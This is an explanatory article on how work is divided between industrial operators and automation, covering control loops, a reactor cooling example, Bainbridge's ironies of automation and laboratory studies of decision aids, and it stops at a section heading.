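# Human-machine interaction in industrial control: how much technical assistance is reasonable

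## What industrial operators do and what counts as assistance

Human-machine interaction in industrial control concerns which work automatic systems do on their own, what people can see of that work, and how they step in. In most plants, from refineries and power stations to yoghurt-packing lines, automatic equipment handles the routine work and operators deal with whatever it cannot. An operator monitors and controls a plant or machine from a control room or on the shop floor. Digital and AI systems now take on some of the monitoring and thinking too. Whether that help suits operators depends a good deal on the job they already do.

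### Control loops, screens and shutdown systems

The smallest unit of automatic control is the control loop. A sensor measures a quantity such as temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, the set point, and computes a correction from the difference. An actuator, usually a valve in a process plant, carries out the correction. The sensor then measures how the process responds, and the cycle repeats.

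A simple thermostat only switches the heating on and off, whereas industrial controllers adjust how far a valve is open. Most of them set the valve using the sum of at least two terms, one proportional to the present error and the other to the error accumulated over time. The accumulated term keeps moving the valve until the error is gone, so the controller can hold a temperature exactly on target while a fault in the process slowly gets worse.

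A large plant has hundreds or thousands of these loops, which together make up its basic control layer. The operator station sits above this layer. It is a set of screens showing measurements, trends and alarms, from which a person can change set points, start and stop pumps, or switch a loop to manual. The safety shutdown system is separate from both, with its own sensors, logic and valves, so that one fault cannot disable control and protection together. It acts only when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, and then drives the plant to a safe state, for instance by shutting off the feed.

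*Process industries versus discrete processing* (Müller and Oehm, 2018), a review that compares operators' work in two kinds of plant, places such devices in a longer series of "layers of protection". The first is safer design, such as cooling by natural convection, which needs no pump that could fail. The next layers are safeguards that prevent an event, such as alarms and pressure relief devices, and the last are safeguards that limit the damage, such as fire protection. Unlike the other layers, an alarm protects nothing unless somebody responds to it.

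Operators in a plant like this do what the engineer Thomas Sheridan called supervisory control: automatic controllers run the process, and a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. In continuous plants, which make the same product all the time, interventions are few. Müller and Oehm put them at five or six an hour, each lasting one to four minutes, so more than half of every hour passes without one. Between interventions, operators keep working out what the readings mean under current conditions, because an alarm that signals danger in normal running may mean nothing during maintenance. At shift handover they often write down the values most likely to cause trouble. They also use the pressure drop across a filter to estimate when it will need cleaning, rather than waiting for the alarm.

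### Process plants and packaging lines

In the process industries (chemicals, oil and gas, power, water), the material is a fluid or a shapeless mass inside closed vessels, so control-room operators know it mainly through instruments. Plants can afford sensors for temperature, pressure, flow and level, but often not for a product's exact composition or the rate of heat transfer, which operators have to infer from other readings. One screen may give a tank's level in metres and another in per cent, and sometimes half of the alarms provide no useful information. Field operators out in the plant can see some of what the instruments don't show, such as wax building up on a valve that looks normal from the control room until it stops working properly.

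Faults in these plants seldom halt production, but small ones occur every day, and fixing them often takes judgement. Müller and Oehm describe a pump that starts to make an odd noise. One possible cause is cavitation, in which the pressure in a liquid falls so low that vapour bubbles form and then collapse against the pump. The operator can raise the level in the reactor upstream, slow the pump down, or change the ratio of the ingredients. Raising the level works only if the reactor has room, slowing the pump reduces output, and changing the ratio may ruin the product. The best choice depends on how urgent the order is and how sensitive the chemical is, so no designer could have settled it in advance.

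Discrete production makes or packs separate items. The review covers one part of it, the processing and packaging of consumer goods, where one plant may make 138,000 sweets an hour. There is usually no control room, and operators stand beside the machines, where they can see many of the faults directly. Faults are frequent. They occurred every 4.5 minutes on average during the early life of some dairy packaging machines, and every 748 minutes in a juice bottling plant whose machines were past this stage. Operators can clear most faults in under two minutes by stopping the machine, cleaning up and restarting it.

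Clearing a fault does not remove its cause, though. In another of the review's examples, trays of yoghurt kept falling off a conveyor until an operator coming on shift wiped the belt with a wet sponge. Cardboard dust, which the line had no sensor to detect, had made the belt slippery, so the trays turned about 85 degrees instead of 90.

Training differs as sharply as the faults do. A process operator in Germany has typically completed a three-year vocational course, which sometimes includes time on a training simulator. Even this course prepares operators better for routine work than for disturbances, and field operators estimate that it takes five years to understand a whole plant. On packaging lines, many workers, some of them seasonal, get only a brief introduction to the machine. Müller and Oehm attribute the difference largely to the consequences of a mistake. A stopped packaging line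 loses some cheap items, whereas a chemical reaction continues even if operators are not ready for it. Müller and Oehm acknowledge that their account of packaging work is based largely on informal observation and talks with experts, and call it "somewhat speculative".

They also reject the conclusion that packaging workers already get enough training. In a firm that made photographic paper and film, letting operators solve faults themselves raised machine running time by 6.3%. In another case, operators of computer-controlled machine tools took on a wider range of tasks, and downtime fell from 150 to 26 minutes a shift, mainly because they learned to prevent faults.

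A process operator has more data than anyone can attend to and needs help selecting and interpreting it, while a packaging operator has too little and might gain more from a record of earlier faults and what fixed them. Such a record is one of the aids Müller and Oehm propose.

### Industry 4.0, Operator 4.0 and Industry 5.0

Much current discussion of assistance in factories uses terms from two political programmes. One of them, Industry 4.0, began in Germany. The computer scientist Wolfgang Wahlster recalls in an interview with the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) that he developed the term in December 2010 during a discussion with Henning Kagermann, a former head of the software company SAP, and the research official Wolf-Dieter Lukas. The public first heard the term at the Hannover trade fair in 2011, and the federal government added it to its high-tech strategy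 late that year.

Industry 4.0 stands for networked, data-driven and increasingly self-organising production. *A Survey on Human Machine Interaction in Industry 4.0* (Krupitzer, Lesch and colleagues, 2020) describes its building block as the cyber-physical system, in which computers monitor and steer a physical process using data that the process feeds back to them. Machines built this way exchange data and control one another, and the commercial aim is to make customised goods at mass-production cost. According to the survey, the operator's responsibility moves "from full control to partial control and supervision". This is a real change for a worker at a stand-alone machine, but refinery control room operators have worked this way for decades.

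"Operator 4.0" is an attempt to say what the person in such a factory should become. Romero, Stahre and colleagues (2016), in *Towards an Operator 4.0 Typology*, define a smart, skilled operator who cooperates with robots and also receives help from machines "as and if needed". They distinguish eight types, each a person plus a technology:

- an exoskeleton, for strength
- augmented reality, which lays digital information over the worker's view
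- virtual reality
- a wearable health tracker
- an intelligent personal assistant
- a collaborative robot
- social networks
- big-data analytics

Most of these belong on the shop floor. A control-room operator would mainly use the assistant and the analytics. The phrase "as and if needed" leaves open the hard question of who or what judges when an operator needs help.

The European Commission's *Industry 5.0* (January 2021) adds three aims to efficiency and profit: human-centred work, sustainability and resilience to disruptions such as a pandemic. It treats workers as an investment rather than a cost. Technology should adapt to workers, and they should be closely involved in designing and introducing it. Every worker should be able to get an explanation of an algorithm's decision.

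That is a fuller account of the operator than the one in Industry 4.0, but it is in tension with the European Commission's other suggestions, which are to make technology so intuitive that workers need no specific skills to use it, and to use AI to guide people through tasks that would otherwise take expertise and training. This may be sensible on a packaging line, but according to Müller and Oehm's evidence, an operator in a process plant cannot run the process without understanding it. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, also warns that total reliance on data and algorithmic control can diminish what human skill contributes.

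Whether Industry 5.0 is a new stage is disputed. In April 2024, two German bodies behind the older programme, the Research Council Industrie 4.0 and the Plattform Industrie 4.0, objected in acatech's *The fourth industrial revolution and the term “Industry 5.0”* (2024) that the newer term has "no new content" and creates uncertainty. (acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences, coordinates the council.) In their joint statement, acatech's *The fourth industrial revolution and „Industry 5.0″*, they say human-centred work was a goal of Industrie 4.0 from the outset. Harald Schöning of Software AG, who represents industry on the council, complained through acatech that the new label confuses small and medium-sized firms that are still adopting Industrie 4.0.

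These critics have a stake in the Industry 4.0 name, but their objection has some merit. The Commission illustrates its new industrial worker with the eight types of Operator 4.0, which Romero and colleagues had explicitly placed within Industry 4.0 five years earlier. The Commission also concedes that Industry 4.0 began with principles of social fairness and sustainability, but objects that the programme paid less attention to them over the following decade. So the two sides disagree mainly about what happened to the original goals, not about what those goals were.

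The Commission describes Industry 5.0 as neither a chronological continuation of Industry 4.0 nor an alternative to it. Mentzas, Hribernik and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence in Industry 5.0*, likewise treat it as a complement, though they already use the term "Operator 5.0". European trade unions, in industriAll Europe's *From Industry 4.0 to Industry 5.0* (2024), call it an industrial policy concept built on the same digital technologies as Industry 4.0. Khan, Tumrani and colleagues (2026), in *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0*, still find no consensus on its boundaries and no new technical foundation comparable to steam or electricity. Krupitzer and colleagues recount that sceptics had earlier raised much the same objection to Industry 4.0.

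Industry 5.0 is best read as changing the stated aims but not the machines. For operators, the label matters less than whether those aims are applied in the control room. Khan and colleagues write that developers often call a system human-centric without showing that workers gain anything measurable from it. In March 2026, the European Commission presented a prototype tool that organisations could use to assess themselves against the three aims. None of these programmes specifies how much assistance to provide.

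### A reactor that is losing its cooling

Suppose a stirred tank holds a few tonnes of liquid. Steam heats it to 80 °C, then a pump slowly feeds in a second ingredient, starting a reaction that gives off heat. From then on the tank needs cooling, so water at 20 °C runs through a jacket around it, and a control loop adjusts the water valve to hold the tank at 80 °C. The valve is normally about 40% open.

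A strainer in the water line starts to clog. Less water passes at any given valve opening, so the controller opens the valve further, to 55% and then to 75%, and the temperature stays at 80 °C. The temperature starts to climb only once the valve is fully open.

The temperature then climbs faster and faster. The tank warms whenever the reaction produces more heat than the jacket removes. For a given flow of water, the heat removed is roughly proportional to the temperature difference between the tank and the water. The heat produced rises much more steeply with temperature, since reaction rates double with every 10 °C by a common rule of thumb. When the tank warms from 80 to 90 °C, the temperature difference grows from 60 to 70 degrees, so the jacket removes about a sixth more heat, while the reaction produces about twice as much.

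The operator has several options but cannot pause the process while choosing among them. The plant may have other coolants on hand, such as chilled water or refrigerated glycol. The operator can also stop the feed, which cuts off the supply of reactants, but the material already in the tank will keep reacting and the batch may be lost.

Two terms from psychology describe the operator's position. Workload is the mental effort a task demands. *Mind, Machine, and Meaning* (Ioniță, Anghel and Boudouh, 2025), a review of research on industrial interfaces, reports that too much information can overload people and worsen their performance. Situation awareness is knowing the current state of the plant, what it means and what is likely to happen next. At the reactor, an operator with situation awareness sees that the valve is at 75%, recognises that the loop is compensating for lost cooling, and foresees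 that its reserve will soon run out.

Operators can have a low workload and still have poor situation awareness. While the loop compensates, the operator has little to do, and one who looks only at the temperature has every reason to think that all is well. Once the valve reaches its limit, alarms sound and the operator suddenly has many decisions to make, just when they understand the plant least. Müller and Oehm point out that operators of heavily automated plants have to anticipate both where a temperature is heading and when the automatic controllers will reach the limits of what they can correct.

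### Six forms of help

Assistance, in the broad sense, is any technical help with noticing, diagnosing, deciding or acting. At the reactor it could take six forms, in order of how much it takes off the operator's hands:

1. A plain reading. The screen shows 80 °C and a valve opening of 75%. The operator has to notice the second number, know that 40% is normal, and work out the rest.
2. An alarm. A horn sounds when the temperature passes 85 °C. The operator no longer has to be looking, but still has to find the cause, perhaps in the middle of an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. An alarm on the valve opening would have come much earlier.
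3. A diagnosis. A message reports that the water flow is too low for the valve opening and that a blocked strainer is the likely reason. What to do about it remains open.
4. A recommended action. The system proposes switching the jacket to chilled water and stopping the feed. The operator judges the proposal and carries it out by hand.
5. An action carried out after consent. The software prepares the switch and waits for the operator to confirm it. The work left is a judgement and one press of a button.
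6. An action carried out without consent. The system switches the coolant and stops the feed by itself, and the operator learns of it from the screen.

The order roughly follows the stages of noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting that researchers commonly use to classify automation, not the sophistication of each form. A shutdown system that closes the feed at 100 °C belongs to the sixth form, but its logic is among the simplest in the plant because it checks one limit and diagnoses nothing. A system that detects a blocked strainer from flow and valve position takes far more engineering, yet it leaves every decision to the operator.

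Real plants also combine these forms of assistance. The temperature loop has been adjusting its valve all afternoon without the operator's approval, and nobody would want to approve each movement. But the loop also kept the fault from showing in the reading the operator was most likely to watch.

The usefulness of a correct diagnosis also depends on when it arrives. While the valve is at 75% and the temperature is steady, the operator can send a colleague to check the strainer, but once the temperature is at 95 °C and rising, the same message may come too late to use.

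## Theories of how to divide work between operator and machine

None of the six forms of help at the reactor suits every plant, so designers need a way to choose among them. Psychologists and engineers have been proposing methods since 1951. The early ones compare what people and machines do well. Most later ones start from what happens to operators after a machine takes over part of their job.

### Fitts's list

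In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors wrote a report on air traffic control that contained 11 short statements about the abilities of people and machines. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint all of them. Slightly shortened, they run:

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
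| detecting faint light or sound | responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| reasoning inductively | doing many things at once |
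| exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list means automating whatever the machine does better and leaving the rest to the operator. At the reactor, the control loop would adjust the water valve and the operator would deal with the clogged strainer. Most plants already divide the work this way.

One objection is that machines have changed. Machine learning lets computers reason inductively, and by 2011 they could already beat people at recognising faces under some conditions. The 1951 report anticipated such changes, noting that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Another objection is that comparing people with machines is paradoxical, because anyone who can describe a task exactly enough to make the comparison can probably build a machine to do it. The operator is then left with the tasks nobody could describe.

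The most damaging objection is that the list treats tasks as separate, as if moving one left the others unchanged. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (the acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automation changes the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. An operator who no longer adjusts the water valve never learns how quickly the tank responds to it, which is knowledge needed to diagnose the strainer.

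Fitts later called the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou defend the list as simple, widely applicable and a good match for what engineers do. However, they expressly defend it as a theory that explains past decisions, not as a guide to new ones, so their defence leaves out most of what a designer would care about. They are more persuasive about other points in the 1951 report, which few people who cite the list mention. The report warned against assuming that people can take over when a complex machine breaks down, noted that pilots who rely on an autopilot may lose their manual skill, and recommended keeping operators active.

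### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single recommendation. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At level 7 it acts on its own and always informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it judges this necessary. At level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the person.

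The last three forms of help at the reactor fit this scale at levels 4, 5 and 7. The first three (the reading, the alarm and the diagnosis) have no obvious place on it, because it covers only deciding and acting. The strainer diagnosis would be at level 1, even though it spares the operator some difficult thinking. Because the scale is a single line, it also implies that every increase in automation takes some control away from the operator.

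In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with the first problem by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system is described by four levels instead of one. The strainer detector is high on acquiring and analysing and at zero on the other two. The shutdown system acquires one measurement, analyses almost nothing, and is at the top of the scale for deciding and acting.

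Researchers now use the term "degree of automation" for how much of a task the machine does, counting both how many stages it covers and how far it goes in each. Two systems can be ranked by degree only if one is at least as automated as the other at every stage. This is not true of the detector and the shutdown system, so neither has the higher degree.

To choose a profile, designers first consider its effects on people: workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Then they consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do. This method is much better than a list of abilities because it starts from the fact that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". One of its predictions is the routine-failure trade-off, in which more automation improves normal performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. Experimenters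 have since measured this trade-off on simulated plants.

The weak point of models based on stages is that the stages describe how one person processes information, while a control room has a crew who talk, share out tasks and trust one another to different degrees. In a reply to the engineer David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe what operators of complex systems do, in which case predictions don't match real-life observations.

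### Treating operator and machine as one system

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed in 1983 that designers describe the operator and machine as one system. They defined a cognitive system as anything that pursues goals, plans using knowledge of itself and its surroundings, and changes its plans when it has to. An operator and a controller together form a joint cognitive system. Designers who take this approach judge the pair by whether it keeps the reactor under control, regardless of which of them performs each step.

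Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, show what goes wrong otherwise, using a standard model of a machine. The machine is always in one of a set of states S, accepts an input from a set I and produces an output from a set O. Two rules settle everything it does:

- next state: S × I → S
- next output: S × I → O

If a person supplies the input, it has to be one of the inputs in I. Otherwise the machine does nothing, goes to a default state, or misreads the input and enters an unplanned state. A designer who works this way needs the operator to behave like a second machine with a fixed set of responses. For example, an assistance system at the reactor might offer only "strainer blocked" and "valve stuck" as possible causes of low flow. An operator who knows that a colleague has just diverted the cooling water to another tank then has no way to enter that cause.

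This criticism is right, but it gives designers little to go on. De Winter and Dodou object that theories of this kind do not settle whether to automate a given function, and that no experiment could easily prove them wrong. Dekker and Woods want designers to ask how to make people and automation work well together, but a project team must still decide by a deadline whether software or a person will stop the feed. The most usable version of the idea seems to be a middle course, taken in a review by Roth and others that *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites. Designers set out several divisions of work and examine the trade-offs between them, including trust and the quality of the resulting jobs.

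The socio-technical approach considers the organisation as well as the operator and the machine. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London developed it from 1951 onwards. Its principle, joint optimisation, is that the technology, the jobs and the organisation should be designed together, because improving one alone can make the whole work worse. In *The Challenge of Socio-Technical Work Design*, Hirsch-Kreinsen (2026) finds this principle behind both Industry 4.0 and Industry 5.0. According to the sociologist, digital systems can either give workers strict instructions, which narrows their discretion and lowers the skill they need, or assist them in a way that leaves room for varied work and learning. Hirsch-Kreinsen prefers the second option, which also requires organisational changes, such as giving operators some of the planning as well as the execution, and letting teams organise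 themselves.

Hirsch-Kreinsen also criticizes the approach as too voluntaristic, because it treats good work design as something a firm can simply choose. Better jobs benefit firms only in the long run, while the costs are immediate and hard to estimate, which deters small firms in particular. The approach also tends to treat a work system as something to set up once, although firms keep changing their software and suppliers. Some workers also do not want what it offers. In low-skilled logistics jobs, Hirsch-Kreinsen's own research found that people often preferred familiar, predictable routines because they were less stressful, and workers have rejected experiments with group work several times. Hirsch-Kreinsen's text is an essay rather than a systematic study, but these findings count against the assumption that every operator wants more discretion.

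### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the most influential account of what automation does to operators. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argues that a designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody picked these tasks because they suit a person or belong together, and often nobody has thought about what support they need. Broadly, the operator has to watch that the automation is working and take over when it isn't.

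Taking over from the automation requires manual skill. Experienced process operators move a temperature or a flow to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Operators lose this skill without practice, especially the feel for how much to adjust and when, so someone who has watched the automation for years may control the process like a beginner. At the reactor, this operator might switch the water valve to manual, open it too far, see the temperature drop and close it too far. They then cannot tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. Because something has already gone wrong when they take over, they need more skill than usual.

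Diagnostic skill fades in a similar way. People remember how a plant behaves if they use the knowledge often, and they learn it by acting on the process and seeing what follows, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over because an alarm has just gone off has no time to do that.

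Monitoring is also difficult for operators. Citing vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge held that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm system therefore has to monitor the process, but someone must still notice when the alarm system fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

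A worse problem with monitoring is that the operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly. Plants use a computer for some decisions because it weighs more variables, more quickly, than a person can, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the plant brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task.

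The half-hour limit probably applies less to a busy control room than to a laboratory display. Müller and Oehm's process operators step in five or six times an hour and spend much of the time between interventions working out what the readings mean. The point about checking the computer's decisions does not depend on attention span, and it gets stronger as the software improves.

If automation leaves operators no practice on the job, they need to get it through a short period of manual control in each shift or on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so operators need general strategies for solving problems as well as drilled responses. It is no use training them to follow written procedures and then relying on them to work out what to do when the procedures do not cover a situation. The most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator to intervene, may therefore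 require the most spending on operator training.

Bainbridge based the argument on earlier studies, not a new experiment. She added that the right remedy depends on the size of the plant, how fast it changes, how often it fails and what a shutdown costs. The paper explains why more automation might make failures worse, but does not estimate how much worse.

### Accidents and human variability

Strauch (2017), also titled *Ironies of Automation*, compared Bainbridge's argument with later accidents. Strauch had retired from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents. One of the closest matches was an accident on a cruise ship. The captains gave the automatic steering system the wrong sea state, raised its steering limit to silence some alarms, and left the bridge. The second mate saw the ship turning more and more sharply and took the wheel. The manual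 corrections made the swings larger, as Bainbridge had predicted for an operator out of practice, until the ship heeled 24 degrees and 298 people were hurt.

Strauch also found problems that Bainbridge had not described. Automation can hide the fact that an operator was never very good, until conditions arise that it doesn't cover. Designers keep adding functions, so people qualify on systems they only partly understand. Company policy often prevents the obvious remedy, which is regular practice by hand. In 2013, pilots at one airline let their speed drop too far on approach. The airline had required them to use full automation as much as possible and had discouraged even occasional manual flying.

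Yet accidents in aviation, refineries and nuclear power became less frequent over the same decades. Around 1983, the United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year. When Strauch wrote, its most recent fatal commercial jet accident had been in 2013. Strauch credits more reliable hardware and software, among other causes. A collection of accidents can show that Bainbridge's mechanisms are real, but it cannot show that plants have too much automation, because it leaves out every flight and batch in which automation prevented a mistake.

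Hollnagel and Dekker extend the criticism from automation to human factors as a whole, the discipline that studies how people and technical systems fit together. In their view, it has treated variability in human performance as a fault and tried to remove it through training, procedures, design and automation. They contrast work-as-imagined, the job that designers and managers have in mind, with work-as-done. The two always differ, and people close the gap by adapting. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams received a new patient monitor that made rapid changes in blood pressure hard to follow. Before each operation they relabelled channels and rearranged windows to get a usable display, which they came to call the "normal" screen. The operator who wiped the slippery conveyor with a wet sponge was adapting in a similar way.

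This correction is useful but incomplete, since the second mate on the cruise ship was also adapting. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that variability has to stay "within acceptable limits", and they advise studying what determines how people do the work, but they offer no way to set those limits. Their argument is strongest against designs that give operators no way to depart from the plan, and weaker against a limit such as the reactor's shutdown temperature, beyond which no improvisation is worth the risk.

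### Giving the solution or supporting understanding

The kind of help a machine gives can matter as much as the amount. Romy Müller, who co-wrote the comparison between process and packaging plants, contrasts two approaches in her German lecture slides on human-machine cooperation, *Mensch-Maschine-Kooperation in hochautomatisierten Systemen*. She writes that an assistance system can reduce mental load by supplying the correct solution, showing operators what to do and offering short cuts, or it can help them to analyse the situation, compare alternatives, criticise proposed solutions and predict consequences.

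One of the slides shows a tank with two inflows, of 60 and 90, and an outflow of 120. An operator who sees three separate numbers has to add and subtract to find out that the tank is filling. If bars show the two inflows stacked beside the outflow, the operator can see the surplus of 30 at once, without the display recommending anything. Ecological interface design, which researchers have tested with professional operators in simulators, develops the same idea for whole plants.

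Müller's main question about ready-made solutions is what happens if the designer did not know about the problem. Suppose the assistant at the reactor has a rule for blocked strainers that triggers when the water flow is too low for the valve opening. One summer the cooling water arrives at 30 °C instead of 20 °C. The controller opens the valve to 75% to compensate, as before, but the flow is normal for that opening, so the rule never triggers. An operator who has learned to wait for the message sees nothing wrong. A display that plots heat removed against valve opening would show that cooling is getting harder, whatever the cause.

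Even when an assistant's rule triggers, its instruction can mislead the operator. *Towards a New Mindset for Interaction Design* (2022), a viewpoint article from the Fraunhofer Institute for Process Engineering and Packaging, describes assistance systems that give operators on chocolate-wrapping lines instructions for clearing faults. The operators remove the jammed bars but leave the badly placed guide rail that caused the jam, so the line soon stops again. Designers could not simply add the missing rules, because packing depends on the temperature of the chocolate, the speed of the machine and the weather. In a humid summer, for example, extra cooling can cause condensation that makes the bars slip on the belt. The article adds that operators have to work out the situation themselves to check whether an instruction fits, so the promised saving in effort comes partly from skipping that check.

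Displays meant to support an operator's understanding also have limits. They can show only what somebody thought to measure, and no display would have revealed the cardboard dust on the yoghurt line. They take time to use, which an operator may not have when the temperature is 95 °C and rising. Bainbridge raised the concern that a display that makes everything obvious may teach operators little about the plant, because people remember information better the more they have had to think about it.

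A record of past faults, which Müller also recommends, is a reasonable compromise. It shows operators what worked before and leaves them to select, adapt and combine the remedies. On a line with frequent faults and briefly trained staff, a plain instruction may still be better for the most common stoppages, provided the system counts how often each one recurs.

### The case for removing the operator

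If people monitor badly, lose their skills and cannot check the computer, a plant might do better without them, and several theorists accept this for part of the work. Müller concludes on the closing slide that if the developer knows and can foresee everything, the system needs no person and full automation follows. Bainbridge argues that failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, as in a pressurised-water reactor, need a reliable automatic response at any price, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Bainbridge would also automate shutdown where it is simple and cheap.

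Partial assistance can be worse than either full automation or manual control. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which computer aid lowered performance because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. If an operator only follows the machine's instructions, an actuator could do the job more reliably.

But a plant without operators still needs people to design, program, maintain and repair the system. Bainbridge noted that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, though those who had collected the figures were reluctant to publish them. The Fraunhofer article describes the unmanned "dark factory" as technically and economically unrealistic for the time being. However, that assessment dates from 2022, and Müller's condition is stricter than necessary. A system that learns may handle situations its developer never listed,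 and it should be compared with a plant's actual operators, who do not foresee everything either.

Designers should therefore ask which functions can run without an operator. A function is a good candidate if the plant has a safe state to go to, if reaching it costs little, and if a person would have no time to think. Emergency shutdown at the reactor meets the last condition at 100 °C, and it prevents a loss far greater than that of the batch. Choosing between chilled water and a slower feed while the temperature is steady meets none of the three conditions.

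### When more automation pays

De Winter and Dodou list expected-value analysis among the more detailed methods that followed Fitts. A very simple version, with invented numbers, shows what such a decision depends on. Suppose a plant is considering letting software carry out actions that it has so far only recommended. Let S be the extra saving per year, f the number of times a year the automation fails, q the added chance that operators mishandle a failure because they now have less practice and know less about the state of the plant, and L the loss when they do. The extra automation pays if

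S > f × q × L

If S = €200,000, q = 0.15 and L = €2 million, each failure costs an extra 0.15 × €2 million = €300,000 on average. The annual saving of €200,000 therefore breaks even with two failures every three years. The plant gains €50,000 a year if it has one failure every two years, and loses €100,000 a year if it has one every year.

Of the four quantities, plants usually know S best, because it shows up in wages, yield and spoiled batches. They can estimate L from past incidents and hazard studies, though only roughly for the worst cases. The failure rate f is harder to estimate because a new system has no record. If failures occur at random, then even after three years without one, the rate could still be as high as one a year at the usual 95% confidence level. The plant would need four and a half years without a failure to be equally confident that the rate is below break-even.

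Plants rarely know q. To measure it, they would need to compare how crews handle the same failure after working with more and with less automation, and few have reason to run such a comparison. Yet the answer depends on q as much as on anything else. A plant that can tolerate two failures a year if q is 0.05 can tolerate only one every three years if q is 0.30.

Bainbridge's argument also implies that lowering f can raise q. Suppose the supplier makes the software more reliable, and f falls from one failure a year to one every two years. If operators then get so little practice that q rises from 0.15 to 0.30, the expected loss is still €300,000 a year.

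Training can reduce q directly. If €50,000 a year of simulator practice halved q from 0.15 to 0.075, the net saving would drop to €150,000, but so would the average cost of each failure. The plant could then tolerate one failure a year instead of two every three years. Few plants have measured whether a given course halves q, either.

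## Laboratory experiments on simulated plants

Laboratory experiments can compare different degrees of automation, which is rarely done in real plants. Experimenters train people to run a small simulated plant, randomly assign them to different degrees of automation, and make the automation fail at a chosen moment. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the degree of automation. The drawbacks are that the simulated plant is small, the work lasts hours rather than years, and the operators are usually students.

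### A life-support plant with three aids

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, reported two such experiments from Berlin. Their plant was a computer simulation of the equipment that keeps the air in a space capsule breathable. It normally runs by itself, like the temperature loop at the reactor. Occasionally a valve blocks, leaks or sticks open, or a sensor fails, and a red light comes on. The operator has to find the cause and send the matching repair order. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected part by hand, and the light stays red if the order was wrong.

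The screen hides most readings until the operator clicks on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, which then shows its values for ten seconds. Real control rooms don't work like this, but the clicks let the experimenters record what each person looked at before deciding. Two side tasks kept the operators busy. They had to note the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

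The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group worked by hand throughout. The others each had one of three aids:

- The diagnosing aid named the cause of the fault and left the rest to the student.
- The recommending aid also listed the actions to take, which the student carried out.
- The acting aid did all this and, once the student confirmed, carried out the actions itself.

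After a day of training, the students worked through five blocks of 40 minutes, with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the aids were available in the middle three. The experimenters warned the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and told them to check every diagnosis. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then gave a wrong diagnosis for an extra fault at the end of the fourth block.

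### Gains in normal running and losses afterwards

All three aids helped as long as they worked properly. In the first block, the groups diagnosed between 81% and 87% of faults correctly. The groups with an aid then reached about 100%, while the group without one improved to 91%. The acting aid brought the largest gains in speed and control, and students who used it reported the biggest drop in workload.

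| Aid | Time to the correct repair order | Time with oxygen out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing | 28.3 s | 143 s | 6 of 14 |
| Recommending | 28.5 s | 138 s | 7 of 14 |
| Acting | 20.9 s | 103 s | 5 of 14 |

The better oxygen control is to be expected, since only the acting aid did any of the controlling. The faster repair orders are more surprising, because all three aids supplied the same diagnosis. Students with the acting aid accepted it sooner, and for the most complex faults they tended to skip the small test adjustments needed to tell two similar causes apart. Some of the improvement in normal running therefore came from less checking, which does harm only when the diagnosis is wrong.

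Return-to-manual performance is how well people do a task by hand after the automation that did it has failed. In the last block, students who had used the diagnosing or recommending aid kept the oxygen in range better than they had in the first, as expected after hours of practice. Students who had used the acting aid did slightly worse than at the start, although their ability to diagnose faults had not suffered. This fits Bainbridge's argument that operators lose manual skill when they stop using it, but it is more accurate to say that these students never gained it. Manzey and colleagues call the signs weak, and they established the difference by pooling the two groups that had carried out the actions themselves. However, the difference appeared after only two hours with the aid.

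### Why people follow a wrong diagnosis

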